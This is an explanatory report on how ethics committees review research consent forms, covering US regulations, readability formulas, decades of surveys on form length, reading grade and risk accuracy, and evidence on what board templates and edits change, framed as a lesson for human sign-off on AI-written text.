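# Committee Review Before Release: The Record of Consent Forms and What It Implies for Human Sign-off on AI Text

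## What ethics committees check in a consent form, and how readability is measured

A consent form tells a potential research participant what a study involves and records their agreement to take part. In the United States, a committee called the institutional review board (IRB) must approve the form before researchers may use it in a federally funded study or a drug trial. Research ethics committees do the same job in other countries. This system is about fifty years old, and researchers have measured the forms it produces for most of that time, so consent forms offer unusually good evidence on whether approval before release makes a document better for its reader. Lawmakers have begun to apply the same check to AI-written text, by requiring or rewarding a person's approval before a message goes out. Approval leaves a record that somebody looked at the document, but it takes separate evidence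 to show whether the document became clearer or more accurate for the reader.

### The board and its legal duty

Independent review of US research started as administrative policy. Gartel, Scuderi and Servay (2020), in *Implementation of Common Rule Changes to the Informed Consent Form*, mention a 1966 statement in which the Surgeon General stressed the need for such review before a project began. In 1972 the Associated Press reported on the Tuskegee study, whose researchers had followed Black men with syphilis for forty years without telling them they were in a study or offering adequate treatment once it existed. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which made IRB review a condition of research funding from the federal health department. In 1981 the department rewrote its rules, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued parallel ones that bind drug and device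 studies regardless of who pays for them. In 1991 the federal agencies that fund research adopted a shared text, the Common Rule, which is part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46).

The current text of *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR requires each board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no tie to the institution. One experienced member may handle low-risk studies and minor changes. All other research goes to a meeting and needs the votes of a majority of those present. The board may approve a study, require changes or refuse it. The institution's officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they can't let one proceed without the board's approval.

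Section 46.116 sets out what a researcher has to tell participants. There are nine basic elements:

- the fact that this is research, with its purpose, duration and procedures
- foreseeable risks
- likely benefits
- alternative treatments
- confidentiality
- compensation and treatment for injury, if the study carries more than minimal risk
- whom to contact
- the fact that participation is voluntary
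- what may happen later to identifiable data and tissue samples

Nine more elements apply where relevant, such as extra costs to the participant or plans to sequence a whole genome. *The Evolution of Consent Forms for Research* (Albala, Doyle and Appelbaum, 2010) points out that the 1974 regulations already had the same eight basic elements as the rules in force when it was written. The ninth basic element, on data and samples, came with a later revision that also put a short summary at the top of the form.

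The Common Rule also requires the information to be in "language understandable to the subject", and the FDA's rule, *21 CFR 50.20 General requirements for informed consent*, has the same wording. A reviewer can tick off the nine elements one by one, but the board has to use its judgment about whether the language is understandable, because the Common Rule sets no reading level and doesn't require anyone to try the form on a reader.

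### One form's path to approval

Gartel and colleagues, two of whom worked for the review board at the Ochsner Clinic Foundation in New Orleans, describe how a consent form gets through the board's review. The company sponsoring a trial typically sends the hospital a model consent form along with the protocol, which sets out how the study will run. A research coordinator copies the sponsor's wording into the board's template, which contains the language the state and the institution require. The sponsor's form and the template often cover the same elements in different words, so the coordinator has to watch for duplicates.

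The package then goes to the board's staff, who check it against the basic requirements, and every member gets access to it before the meeting. One member, the consent reviewer, checks that the form contains the required elements, looks for repetition and for language that isn't simple enough, and compares the form with the protocol and the drug information to make sure the procedures and risks match. At the meeting, the investigator presents the study, answers questions and leaves. The members then discuss the form and amend it as needed. The approved version goes back to the investigator and then to the sponsor, after which the hospital can start giving it to participants.

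Most of these checks compare one document with another. The exception is the check for simple language, which requires the reviewer to guess how the text will read to someone else. Gartel and colleagues describe no step in which a prospective participant reads the draft and answers questions about it.

Boards pay attention to the consent form. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading academic medical centers. Members discussed consent in 102 of 104 reviews, and in 92 they questioned something about it or asked for a change. They were less reliable in reviewing the study itself. In 91 reviews the application had not dealt adequately with the balance of risks and benefits, and in 52 of those the members never mentioned it.

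Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, submitted two studies to 35 boards, all but one of them German, and counted the requests they received. One study screened children for an inherited disease and the other tested a device for stroke patients. No board objected to either study, but the boards asked for 65 changes to the consent documents. Of these, 23 concerned readability, syntax, usage or grammar, 15 concerned content, 11 data protection, and only two the risks of the intervention. Kästner and colleagues conclude that boards fulfill their mission to protect participants, but the counts seem too weak to support this conclusion, because they measure how much work the boards did. The largest category also counts a corrected comma the same as a rewritten paragraph, so it doesn't even establish that the forms became easier to read.

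A board also cannot learn everything about consent from a written form. Researchers usually talk people through a study, and OHRP's *Tips on Informed Consent*, advice from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, describes consent as "a process, not just a form". The board has the legal power to observe that conversation or send someone to do so, but at its meeting it approves the document. According to *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, an article on how to measure the quality of boards, a signature can show afterwards that consent took place, but only an observer could report on the circumstances, such as whether the person had time to think. Participants' understanding may therefore depend on how patiently a nurse explains the study as well as on the quality of the form. Albala and colleagues acknowledge that because they examined written forms, they could not judge the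 total information that participants received.

### The Flesch–Kincaid grade

Studies of consent forms commonly report a reading grade, the US school grade that a formula assigns to a text. The usual formula, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, comes from the US Navy. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, wanted to know how hard training manuals were for the sailors who had to use them. They took 18 passages, on subjects such as saluting, rope and laundry, deleted every fifth word and had 531 enlisted personnel fill in the gaps, nine passages each. The same people took a standard reading test, which placed each of them at a school grade. A passage then got the grade at which half of the readers could restore at least 35 percent of the missing words. (Earlier work had found that score comparable to about 75 percent on a multiple-choice test.) Finally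 the team fitted an equation that predicted these grades from the length of sentences and words:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A "grade 8" text is one that about half of eighth-grade readers can follow reasonably well, which is a weaker standard than the label suggests. In the Flesch-Kincaid formula, lengthening the average sentence by one word raises the score by 0.39 of a grade. Adding a syllable to every tenth word raises it by 1.18 grades, about as much as adding three words to every sentence.

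Two sentences about voluntary participation will show how it works. The plain one is:

> You do not have to join this study, and you can leave at any time.

It has 15 words and 17 syllables, since only "study" and "any" have more than one. The first term is 0.39 × 15 = 5.85. Syllables per word come to 17 ÷ 15 = 1.133, and 11.8 × 1.133 = 13.37. The grade is 5.85 + 13.37 − 15.59 = 3.63. The legalistic one is:

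> Participation is voluntary, and a participant may discontinue involvement at any time without incurring penalty.

This also has 15 words, so the first term is again 5.85. But it has 36 syllables, or 2.4 per word, and 11.8 × 2.4 = 28.32. The grade is 5.85 + 28.32 − 15.59 = 18.58, which is past the end of college. The whole gap of 15 grades comes from the length of the words. (Nobody should grade a real document on a single sentence. The Navy's passages averaged 170 words.)

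So far the formula agrees with common sense, but it is easy to game. Adding a period after "voluntary" and dropping the "and" lowers the legalistic version's score from 18.58 to 16.64, though every hard word remains. Kincaid and colleagues themselves noted how easy it is to split sentences when a formula counts sentence length.

The score does not depend on whether a sentence is true. Moving "not" in the plain sentence gives "You do have to join this study, and you can not leave at any time." No board could lawfully approve that, but it still scores 3.63. Albala and colleagues found a real example in a 1978 drug study. The protocol warned that depressed patients on placebo might become more depressed and suicidal, while the consent form said "there is no risk", which scores −2.2.

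The formula also ignores order and layout, so a form can put its most serious risk on the last page, in small type, without changing its grade. And it treats every one-syllable word as easy, including "stent", "sham" and "arm", which in a trial means a treatment group. Paasche-Orlow, Taylor and Brancati (2003), in *Readability Standards for Informed-Consent Forms as Compared with Actual Readability*, warn that short but unfamiliar medical terms make such formulas underestimate how hard medical documents are. The opposite error also occurs. Kincaid and colleagues expected long technical words to inflate the score of a manual whose readers already knew them.

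Microsoft Word 2000, which Paasche-Orlow and colleagues used, introduced another error because it reported no grade above 12. It would have scored the legalistic sentence at 12 instead of 18.58. When they rescored sample consent text from 24 medical schools with the Fry formula, which goes up to 17, the average rose from 10.7 to 13.0. Some of that difference is due to the change of formula, but averages that researchers took from older versions of Word are probably too low.

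The equation from Kincaid and colleagues came within one grade of the measured difficulty for only five of their 18 passages, although they put the accuracy of readability formulas at one grade level. The equation gave a passage on when to salute a grade of 9.3 against a measured 5.8, and one on rope 11.8 against a measured 16.1. Over all 18 passages the errors nearly cancel, with an average of 10.7 predicted and 10.9 measured. That is some reason to trust the formula for comparing large batches of forms, but to distrust it for judging a single form. Some boards use it to judge single forms anyway. Under the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Consent Form Readability* policy, introduced in October 2019, a form goes back to the investigator if its opening summary scores above grade 8.

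### Four results that review might improve

The claim that review improves consent forms could mean any of four things. In rough order, each is harder to measure than the one before and matters more to the reader.

1. *Required content.* The form covers what the rules list and agrees with the protocol. A reviewer can check this at a desk.
2. *Reading grade.* The sentences and words are short enough to earn a low score. Software can check this in a second.
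3. *Comprehension.* Readers can correctly answer questions about the study after reading the form. Somebody has to ask them.
4. *Decisions or harm.* People make choices that suit them better, or avoid an injury they would not have knowingly risked. To attribute this to review, somebody has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

Forms with the same required content can differ greatly in reading grade. Paasche-Orlow and colleagues collected statements that participation is voluntary from medical schools' sample forms and found that they ranged from a fourth-grade to a college reading level. A lower reading grade may not improve comprehension, either. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, which ran inside a large HIV treatment trial, found that comprehension did not vary with the length and complexity of the form. Even a person who understands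 a form perfectly may have decided to join before reading it.

Official oversight of ethics boards focuses on whether they follow the rules. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* reports that assessments of how boards handle consent forms have mostly checked whether the listed elements are present, and that formal checks of how well actual participants can understand and use the forms are rare. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the two agencies overseeing some 2,300 US boards inspect them for compliance with the regulations but have not assessed how well the boards' reviews protect participants. This is partly because protection is hard to assess, since no validated measure exists and boards are only one of several safeguards. The health department has since convened experts to discuss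 possible measures but, according to GAO, has not put any new ones into practice.

The same ladder applies to text written by language models. Sign-off on an AI draft means that a named person approves it before it goes to its recipient. The approver may send the draft unchanged, correct it or discard it, and approval alone does not show how closely anyone read it.

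## How long, how hard and how accurate approved forms have been since the 1970s

Researchers have counted the pages of approved consent forms and scored their reading grades since the early 1980s. Every team that compared the length of earlier and later forms of the same kind found the later ones longer. Reading grades have mostly stayed near 10, about two grades above the level that US boards usually recommend. Far fewer have checked whether the forms are accurate. At the one board where a team checked accuracy over decades, the forms gradually came to agree with the study protocols about the most serious risk.

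### Growth in length

In the earliest comparison, Baker and Taub found that the average form at a Veterans Administration (VA) medical center nearly doubled in length between 1975 and 1982, according to *The Evolution of Consent Forms for Research*. LoVerde, Prochazka and Byyny later measured 88 consecutive forms at the VA medical center in Denver for *Research consent forms* (1989). The forms averaged 84.6 lines, perhaps two pages, which was 58 percent more than in 1982.

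Forms for cancer trials also grew, from a higher starting point. *A comparison of the quality of informed consent* (Malik and Cooper, 2018) examined 310 forms from one institution's phase I trials, the early studies that look mainly for a safe dose. The median form had 12 pages in 1986–1999 and 23 in 2000–2015. *Informing cancer patients*, a Norwegian thesis, found that the number of words in cancer trial forms almost tripled between 1987 and 2007, while the number of separate items of information more than doubled. New items must therefore account for more of the growth than longer treatment of old ones. In Australia, the median form grew from 7 pages in 2000 to 11 in 2005, according to Beardsley and colleagues, as cited by Albala and colleagues. If growth was steady, forms in these five comparisons lengthened by roughly 4 to 10 percent a year.

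Albala and colleagues assembled the longest record from a single board, using the files of one that reviewed a single department's research at a major academic medical center. They drew every third protocol from every third year between 1978 and 2002, and after exclusions they had 215 approved forms, 19 to 29 for each sampled year. Nearly half came from clinical trials and about a third from observational studies, so the sample is broader than the cancer surveys. Albala recorded each form's page count, the most serious risk in the form, and the most serious risk in its protocol.

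In the 1970s the average form was less than a page long, and many were just a paragraph or two. By the mid-1990s the average had passed 4.5 pages. Over the whole period forms grew by about 1.5 pages a decade, and the average never fell from one sampled year to the next. The odds that a form exceeded two pages were 11 times as high for studies with moderate or high risk as for those with little or none. But later forms still tended to be longer after researchers adjusted for risk, so a shift toward riskier research doesn't explain the growth by itself.

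### Agreement between the form and the protocol

Albala sorted risks into categories that ran from no mention of risk, through several degrees of discomfort, to a potentially life-threatening condition. He counted a mismatch when the worst risk in the form fell into a different category from the worst risk in the protocol. About a quarter of the studies (52) had a mismatch, and in 45 of these the form understated the worst risk.

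In the 1978 sample, more than 54 percent of studies had a mismatch between the protocol and the consent form. The odds of a mismatch then fell by about 16 percent a year, and the samples from 1999 and 2002 had none. Some consent forms omitted serious risks. The protocol of a 1981 drug study called suicide "the greatest risk", but the consent form didn't mention it. In 1990, a protocol listed seizures and a low platelet count among a drug's rare side effects, while the form stated that "there are no anticipated psychological or physical risks". As late as 1993, a protocol listed suicide first among three risks, and the form left it out.

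The board had approved every one of these forms, and its own files contained the protocols that contradicted them. Anyone could have found the error by comparing the two documents, without any medical knowledge. So for at least fifteen years the board's approval did not guarantee even the kind of accuracy that is easiest to check.

The later agreement is probably the best evidence in these surveys that approved forms improved in a way that matters to readers. But the sample comes from one board and one department, and nobody checked Albala's coding against a second coder's. The two sampled years with no mismatches cover about 50 forms, so the true mismatch rate could be as high as about 6 percent. Albala compared only the most serious risk, so a form could omit all the lesser ones and still match.

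The method also measures consistency, which isn't quite the same as accuracy, because a form that omitted a risk still matched the protocol if the protocol omitted it too. This happened often in 1978, even though 11 of the 23 studies sampled from that year tested medications, which always carry some risk of side effects. The share of forms that year with inadequate risk information was therefore probably higher than 54 percent, and the improvement since then may be larger than measured.

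Of the forms with two pages or fewer, 43 percent had a mismatch, compared with 9 percent of the longer ones. But the short forms were mostly the early ones, and Albala and colleagues did not separate the effect of length from that of date, so their figures don't show whether forms had to get longer to become accurate. The researchers also point out that forms kept growing after the mismatches had disappeared, so closer attention to risks can't have been the only reason for the growth. That observation rests on the last two sampled years, but it fits the cancer surveys, in which length increased well into the 2000s.

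Other surveys looked for missing information, and their results are less encouraging. Malik and Cooper found that only 57 percent of the phase I cancer forms from 2000–2015 stated that the individual participant might not benefit. That was up from 42 percent in the earlier period, but it is a poor result for trials in which patients may be hoping for a treatment. Many forms also did not mention that unexpected risks or death were possible, or describe the risks to pregnant and breastfeeding women. These forms had a median length of 23 pages, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions.

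Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined 114 publicly available consent forms from trials that involved AI. Twenty-one mentioned no risks, and 66 did not say what type of AI the study used or what it was for. All 114 stated the right to withdraw, but 51 did not say what would happen to a person's data after withdrawal. Su and colleagues rated just over half of the trials as low risk, so some of the failure to mention risks may be defensible. Leaving out the AI is harder to defend, because the public registry entries for the same trials disclosed it more often than the consent forms did.

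### Forms since 2006

Kass and colleagues examined 124 consent forms from HIV trials that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sponsored in 2006, at American and foreign sites. The median form had 22 pages and a reading grade of 9.2. For studies of adults, the median length was 27 pages. In *True simplicity remains elusive for IC forms*, Kass says the wording was simpler than it had been 20 years before but doubts that anyone can absorb 22 pages, however simple each paragraph is.

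Cancer forms are about as long. Relias Media's *Researchers focus on readability of informed consent forms* reports that 20 forms Gerber and colleagues assessed averaged 21 pages. In *Consent Forms in Context*, Hochhauser, a readability consultant who has served on a review board for 20 years, found that another 20 averaged 7,471 words. Hochhauser also came across a cancer form of 12,028 words, which is longer than the entire 2009 version of the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), at 11,720 words.

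One consent form for a medical device study was even longer. *Survey From CDRH Officials Finds Informed Consent Process Needs Improving* (Brennan, 2019) describes a study by six FDA officials of 399 forms from applications to test devices in people, filed in fiscal years 2015 and 2016. The forms averaged 13 pages and 4,883 words, but they ranged from 790 to 17,115 words. At 240 words a minute, a common estimate of adult reading speed, the longest would take 71 minutes to read. The officials judged that the forms met the FDA's regulatory requirements but that their difficulty may have impeded understanding.

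The COVID-19 vaccine trials of 2020 enrolled more than 100,000 Americans, and their consent forms came after a revision of the Common Rule that called for clearer ones. *Assessment of Length and Readability of Informed Consent Documents* (Emanuel and Boyle, 2021) covers the forms for the AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Moderna and Pfizer trials. The forms averaged 8,333 words, or 35 minutes of reading. The privacy section averaged 1,866 words and the risk section 1,074. Yet only one of the four forms indicated that people who received a placebo might later get the vaccine, and it did so obliquely, though this was surely among the most important things to know when deciding whether to join a vaccine trial during a pandemic.

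Page counts are a poor measure of length because they depend on layout. Pfizer's form had 7,828 words and AstraZeneca's had 7,821, but Pfizer's took up 25 pages, almost 50 percent more than AstraZeneca's 17. Most of the older surveys reported only page counts.

British forms for early trials are as long as American ones. Dodd, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the small print*, collected the information leaflets for all 46 phase I trials that one Liverpool research center ran between 2017 and 2022. The leaflets averaged 8,426 words, and the shortest had 2,343. Leaflets from companies were about 2,000 words longer than those from universities, but there were only eight university trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

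Tanzania is the exception. Kato, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Readability of health research informed consent forms*, sampled 266 English-language forms that the country's national ethics committee approved in 2020 and 2021. The median length was 3 pages and 832 words. Most of the forms were for studies other than clinical trials, but even the 34 trial forms had a median of only 2,246 words, about a quarter of the average for the COVID-19 vaccine trials. Committee approval evidently doesn't require a long form, though Kato and colleagues did not check whether the short forms omitted anything important.

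### Publicly posted forms

Until recently, anyone who wanted to study consent forms had to get them from a board, a hospital or a sponsor. The revised Common Rule requires researchers on federally funded clinical trials to post a form on a public website within 60 days of the last participant's final visit. Many use ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, and people studying consent forms can now survey thousands from different institutions at once.

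However, the posted forms are not a random sample. Axson, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Consent Form Reporting on ClinicalTrials.Gov, 2013-2023*, looked up 10,311 NIH-funded trials and found forms for 1,716. Even among trials that finished after posting became mandatory, only about 30 percent had posted one. This isn't a compliance rate, because Axson and colleagues could not tell which trials the rule covered. The median posted form had 10 pages, fewer than in most of the surveys of drug trials. A third of the 10,311 trials tested behavioral interventions, such as counseling, which may need less explanation than a new drug.

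In *Characterization of key information sections in informed consent forms posted on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Gelinas, Morrell and colleagues (2023) examined 102 forms from federally funded treatment trials that began after January 2019. They could not identify the opening summary required by the revised rule in 26 of the forms. Those 26 averaged 9.9 pages, while the 76 with a summary averaged 12.6. The summary took up 1.3 pages, which accounts for about half of the difference. The rest may come from the kinds of trial, since half of the forms without a summary came from trials with a behavioral intervention, compared with 30 percent of the others.

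The largest survey by far is *Unveiling readability challenges* (Zai, Faro and Allison, 2024). The team downloaded every consent form they could find on ClinicalTrials.gov for US studies that began between 2005 and 2024, and analyzed 5,239 of them by computer. The average length was 14 pages, which is probably somewhat too high because the team kept files of up to 100 pages, and some of these may have contained more than the consent form. Zai and colleagues reported no trend in length, and none of the other surveys of posted forms compared earlier forms with later ones, so it is unclear whether forms in general are still growing.

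### Reading grades

The average reading grade in the survey by Zai and colleagues was 10.99, and 91 percent of the forms scored above grade 8. Smaller surveys give similar results. The COVID-19 vaccine forms and the Liverpool leaflets both averaged 9.9, the Tanzanian forms had a median of 10.1, and the device forms averaged at least grade 10. In *Readability of informed consent forms in clinical trials*, 45 forms from a skin research center averaged 10.7, with a single form at grade 8. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, give the same grade, 10.7, for the 21-page form that Bristol Myers Squibb used in a stroke-prevention trial from 2019 to 2022. (They went on to test whether rewritten versions improved comprehension.)

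The Tanzanian forms scored about the same for readability as vaccine forms ten times as long. Within the Tanzanian sample, too, page count and reading grade had almost no correlation (−0.11). A board that shortened its forms could not assume it had also made them easier to read.

The administrative parts of a form tend to be harder to read than the rest. In the HIV trials, the confidentiality sections had a median grade of 12.35, about three grades above the forms as a whole. In the COVID-19 vaccine forms, the privacy sections averaged grade 11.8. In the 21 approved forms reviewed in *A Booklet on Participants' Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research*, information on participants' rights made up 44 percent of the words and was harder to read than the description of the trial.

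Reading grades have probably improved since the 1980s, but nobody can say by how much. LoVerde and colleagues reported an average of 13.4 and no progress since 1982, while Kass's figure for 2006 was 9.2. The two figures are hard to compare because LoVerde and colleagues used the Fry formula and forms from all kinds of research at one hospital. The Fry formula sometimes gives higher grades than Flesch–Kincaid, as it did for the medical schools' sample text, but the two formulas gave the same average for the Liverpool leaflets.

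The choice of formula can matter even more. The SMOG index (Simple Measure of Gobbledygook) depends only on the average number of long words, those with three or more syllables, per sentence. Dodd and colleagues found that the leaflets averaged grade 9.9 on Flesch–Kincaid but 13.5 on SMOG, which moves them from the first years of high school to college. Su and colleagues, who also used SMOG, set their limit at 13, or about three long words per sentence. Only 14 percent of the forms in their sample of AI trials were both below that limit and short enough to read in ten minutes.

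The two studies that applied the same formula to earlier and later forms found different trends. At the institution that Malik and Cooper studied, the median Flesch–Kincaid grade of phase I cancer forms rose from 8.8 to 10.7, and the share at grade 8 or below fell from 21 to 12 percent. Zai and colleagues found that the share of forms at grade 10 or above declined over two decades, while the median stayed stable and the share at grade 8 or below showed no clear trend. Boards or researchers may have fixed the hardest forms and left the typical one alone. The decline could also reflect a change in which studies posted their forms, because hardly any did before 2017.

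The main surveys, roughly in order of the period they cover:

| Period | Forms | Length | Reading grade | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1982 | One VA medical center | Mean nearly doubled | – | Baker and Taub, via Albala and colleagues |
| 1978–2002 | 215, one US department | Under 1 page to over 4.5 by the mid-1990s | – | Albala and colleagues |
| 1980s | 88, Denver VA | Mean 84.6 lines, up 58% since 1982 | 13.4 (Fry) | LoVerde and colleagues |
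| 1986–2015 | 310, phase I cancer trials, one institution | Median 12 to 23 pages | 8.8 to 10.7 | Malik and Cooper |
| 1987–2007 | Cancer trials | Words almost tripled | – | *Informing cancer patients* |
| 2000–2005 | Clinical trials, Australia | Median 7 to 11 pages | – | Beardsley, via Albala and colleagues |
| 2006 | 124, HIV trials, US and abroad | Median 22 pages | 9.2 | Kass, in *True simplicity remains elusive for IC forms* |
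| 2005–2024 | 5,239, posted, US | Mean 14 pages | 11.0 | Zai and colleagues |
| 2013–2023 | 1,716, posted, NIH-funded | Median 10 pages | – | Axson and colleagues |
| 2015–2016 | 399, device trials, US | Mean 4,883 words | At least 10 | Brennan |
| 2017–2022 | 46, phase I trials, Liverpool | Mean 8,426 words | 9.9 (13.5 by SMOG) | Dodd and colleagues |
| 2019–2021 | 102, posted, federally funded | Mean 12.6 pages with a summary, 9.9 without | About 10 (SMOG) | Gelinas and colleagues |
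| 2020 | 4, COVID-19 vaccine trials | Mean 8,333 words | 9.9 | Emanuel and Boyle |
| 2020–2021 | 266, Tanzania | Median 832 words | 10.1 | Kato and colleagues |

### Whether review caused these trends

The figures in the length column cover different kinds of research, so they don't form a single trend. Forms in Albala's department averaged under five pages in the mid-1990s, while phase I cancer forms elsewhere already had a median of about 12. The HIV trial forms of a decade later, at 22 pages, were almost five times as long as the department's, but most of that gap may reflect the difference between one department's mixed research and large drug trials. Comparisons within one institution or field are much better evidence of change over time, and all of them show growth.

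Even those comparisons don't account for changes in the research itself. Hochhauser recalls that early trials typically compared one drug with a placebo, and that forms had perhaps three or four pages. Later trials combined several drugs at different doses and added genetic sub-studies, privacy notices and plans for future research, so one consent form might contain up to five documents. Forms may have grown longer only because studies became more complicated. Testing this would require comparing forms from different decades for trials of similar complexity, which none of these surveys did.

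A more basic problem is that these surveys cannot show whether the boards deserve credit or blame. All of them measured finished forms, and none included a group of similar studies that went ahead without review. Page counts could have risen because boards lengthened forms that would otherwise have stayed short, but they could equally have risen while boards restrained sponsors who would have written even more.

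The approval requirement alone can't explain why the forms in Albala's study became more accurate. The department's forms needed the board's approval in 1978 just as they did in 2002, and the rules already required a description of foreseeable risks. Yet over half of the forms disagreed with their protocols at the start and none did at the end. Albala and colleagues suggest that federal oversight became stricter, that board members gained experience, and that public attention and lawsuits may have helped, but they call this speculation. If they are right, accuracy improved because people wrote and checked the forms more carefully, or because the consequences of not doing so changed.

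The surveys give stronger evidence of what approval fails to ensure. Of the posted forms that Zai and colleagues scored, 4,768 were above grade 8. Even allowing for errors in the formula, many forms have passed review without meeting the reading level that boards recommend.

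## What committees' templates and edits do to a form

To isolate the board's own contribution, some researchers have scored the templates that boards write, and others have compared the same form before and after review. The templates rarely meet the boards' own reading standards. When a board edits a form that another body has already approved, the form usually gets longer and a little harder to read. There is much less evidence on a form's first review, where a board probably has the most to contribute.

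### Template text

A template is model consent text that a board gives researchers to copy and fill in. Participants end up reading much of it. Researchers often copy long passages word for word, according to CBS News' *Consent Forms*. Some of the text is boilerplate, which is standard wording that the institution requires in every form.

In the winter of 2001–2002, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues searched the websites of 123 US medical schools and could use 114 of them. Sixty-one boards set a maximum reading grade for consent forms, ranging from 5 to 10 and most often 8. Another 47 asked only for something like "simple lay language", and six gave no guidance on readability. The boards' own sample text averaged grade 10.6. At the 61 boards with a numerical limit, the sample text exceeded it by 2.8 grades on average, and only five boards (8 percent) kept within it.

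The difficulty of medicine can't explain this, because template text mostly covers points that are much the same in every study. One board explained the likely benefits at a sixth-grade level: "You may receive no direct benefit from being in this study." Another board, writing at a college level, first stated that the research physician "treats all subjects under a specific protocol to obtain generalizable knowledge", and only then that the patient might or might not benefit. A reader could miss that the college-level version is about whether the study will help them.

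A few boards kept to their limits. The State University of New York's Downstate medical school asked for a grade 6 reading level and supplied text that scored 5.8, so a low limit can be met. But schools in areas with low literacy rates wrote no more plainly than the others, so boards apparently did not adjust their templates to their likely readers.

For *The Appropriateness of Language Found in Research Consent Form Templates* (2017), Villafranca, Kereliuk and colleagues visited the websites of 124 medical school boards in the US, the UK, Canada, South Africa, and Australia and New Zealand, and found templates on 94. Twenty-two boards had a numerical limit on reading level, and only two met it. Templates exceeded the limits by an average of 1.33 grades, less than in the 2003 survey, though the countries and the software also differed. Templates from boards with a limit were no easier to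 read than those from boards without one.

Villafranca and colleagues also examined what made the templates hard to read. They compared the text with science passages written for different school grades on sentence length, word length, how familiar the words are, and how easily a reader can picture what they refer to. The templates' sentences were shorter than those in eighth-grade passages, partly because templates contain many headings and fragments, but their words were as long as those in passages about four grades higher. A board that wants a plainer template should therefore replace words, because splitting sentences would help little.

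Their main result, that none of the 94 templates scored at grade 8 or below on every measure, is less informative. None would have passed even with a limit of 12, but this may be because of a single measure, how easily readers can picture the words. On that measure the average template was 13 grades above the standard, or at about grade 21, although the science passages went no higher than grade 12. Words like "consent" and "risk" are hard to picture in any document, so a template could fail this test and still be clear.

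Standard text also makes up a large part of the finished form. In *The Readability of Information and Consent Forms in Clinical Research in France*, Ménoni, Lucas and colleagues (2010) split 275 French forms into medical and statutory passages. They scored each for Flesch reading ease, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for easier text. Medical passages had a median of 28 and statutory ones 21, although long medical terms would be expected to lower the medical score. Everyday contracts, such as leases and telephone agreements, had a median of 30. The 21 approved forms in *A Booklet on Participants’ Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research* showed a wider gap, with 41 for the description of the trial and 25 for participants' rights. Boards aren't solely responsible for these passages, because legislators and sponsors dictate some of the wording. Still, the hardest part of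 a form tends to change least from study to study, so an institution could fix it once and improve every form that uses it.

### Templates after federal investigations

The 2003 survey also suggests that boards write more plainly when somebody checks on them. OHRP, the federal oversight office, had recently placed 52 of the 114 schools under oversight because of signs that they were not complying. Sample text from these schools averaged grade 10.2, compared with 10.9 at the others. The average was 9.8 at schools where the oversight began before they posted their text.

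The timing makes it more likely that oversight caused the difference. The gap was widest where the investigation came before the school posted its text, and an investigation can't affect text that is already posted. But schools that attracted investigators may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Changes within the same schools are better evidence. In *Readability of Consent Form Templates*, Paasche-Orlow, Brancati and colleagues (2013) repeated the survey with 106 schools and found that the average reading level had fallen from grade 10.6 to 9.8. More than two thirds of the schools that OHRP had investigated improved by at least half a grade, compared with less than half of the others. Investigated schools also came closer to their own limits, though boards in general still often exceeded theirs.

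Even this comparison is observational, and an investigated school may have rewritten all its documents at once. But if the investigations did cause the improvement, those boards could have written plainer text all along. They already had a legal duty to require understandable language, and many had a written standard.

By the 2013 survey, schools also supplied template text for HIPAA authorizations, which let researchers use a participant's medical records under the federal health privacy law. The survey found this text especially hard to read, which fits the high reading grade levels of the privacy sections in the COVID-19 vaccine forms.

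### A form's first review

A board could have a poor template and still improve the forms that researchers send in. The most direct test of this is more than thirty years old. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Review Lacks Impact on the Readability of Consent Forms for Research* (Hammerschmidt and Keane, 1992) compared the forms from 65 applications before and after review. No form's reading level improved by more than one grade, though cutting three words from the average sentence would have achieved that. But readability scores don't measure whether a form is complete, so they would not show an improvement if a board had added a missing risk to every form.

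In *Consent Form Readability in University-Sponsored Research*, Goldstein, Frasier and colleagues (1996) examined 284 forms approved by six boards at two universities. The forms averaged a grade 12.2 reading level. For 139 forms from the University of North Carolina, they also searched the boards' files for signs of revision. Researchers had revised 84 of these forms before approval, nearly always once, while 44 appeared to have been approved as submitted. The files for the other 11 were unclear. Revised forms scored no better on readability than the rest.

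Goldstein and colleagues conclude that most revisions did not improve readability, but their comparison can't show this, because they scored only the approved versions. Suppose a board sends back only its hardest drafts, written at a grade 14 reading level, and the researchers bring them down to grade 12. If the forms that needed no revision were also at grade 12, the revisions would seem to have had no effect, even though each had lowered the reading level by two grades. The result does show that revised forms ended up no plainer than the forms the board left alone.

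Kästner and colleagues counted the changes that 35 mostly German boards requested in two European studies. Each study went first to the board at its coordinating hospital, which asked for 19 changes in one study and 15 in the other. No later board asked for more than ten, and four accepted the earlier decision without doing their own review. The later boards had less left to find, or were more willing to trust the first board's approval.

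### Second reviews by local boards

In the United States, a trial at many hospitals traditionally needed local review, in which each hospital's board reviewed a form that had already been approved centrally. This is useful for research because many boards start from the same known text.

*The Effects of Local Review on Informed Consent Documents* (Burman et al., 2003) followed centrally approved forms through local review at 25 sites. The median form came back with 46.5 changes. Of all changes, 85.2 percent had no effect on the meaning and 11.2 percent introduced an error, which would be about five errors in a typical form. If these categories don't overlap, fewer than 4 percent of the changes altered the meaning without introducing an error. The forms' reading grade also rose by 0.9 on average.

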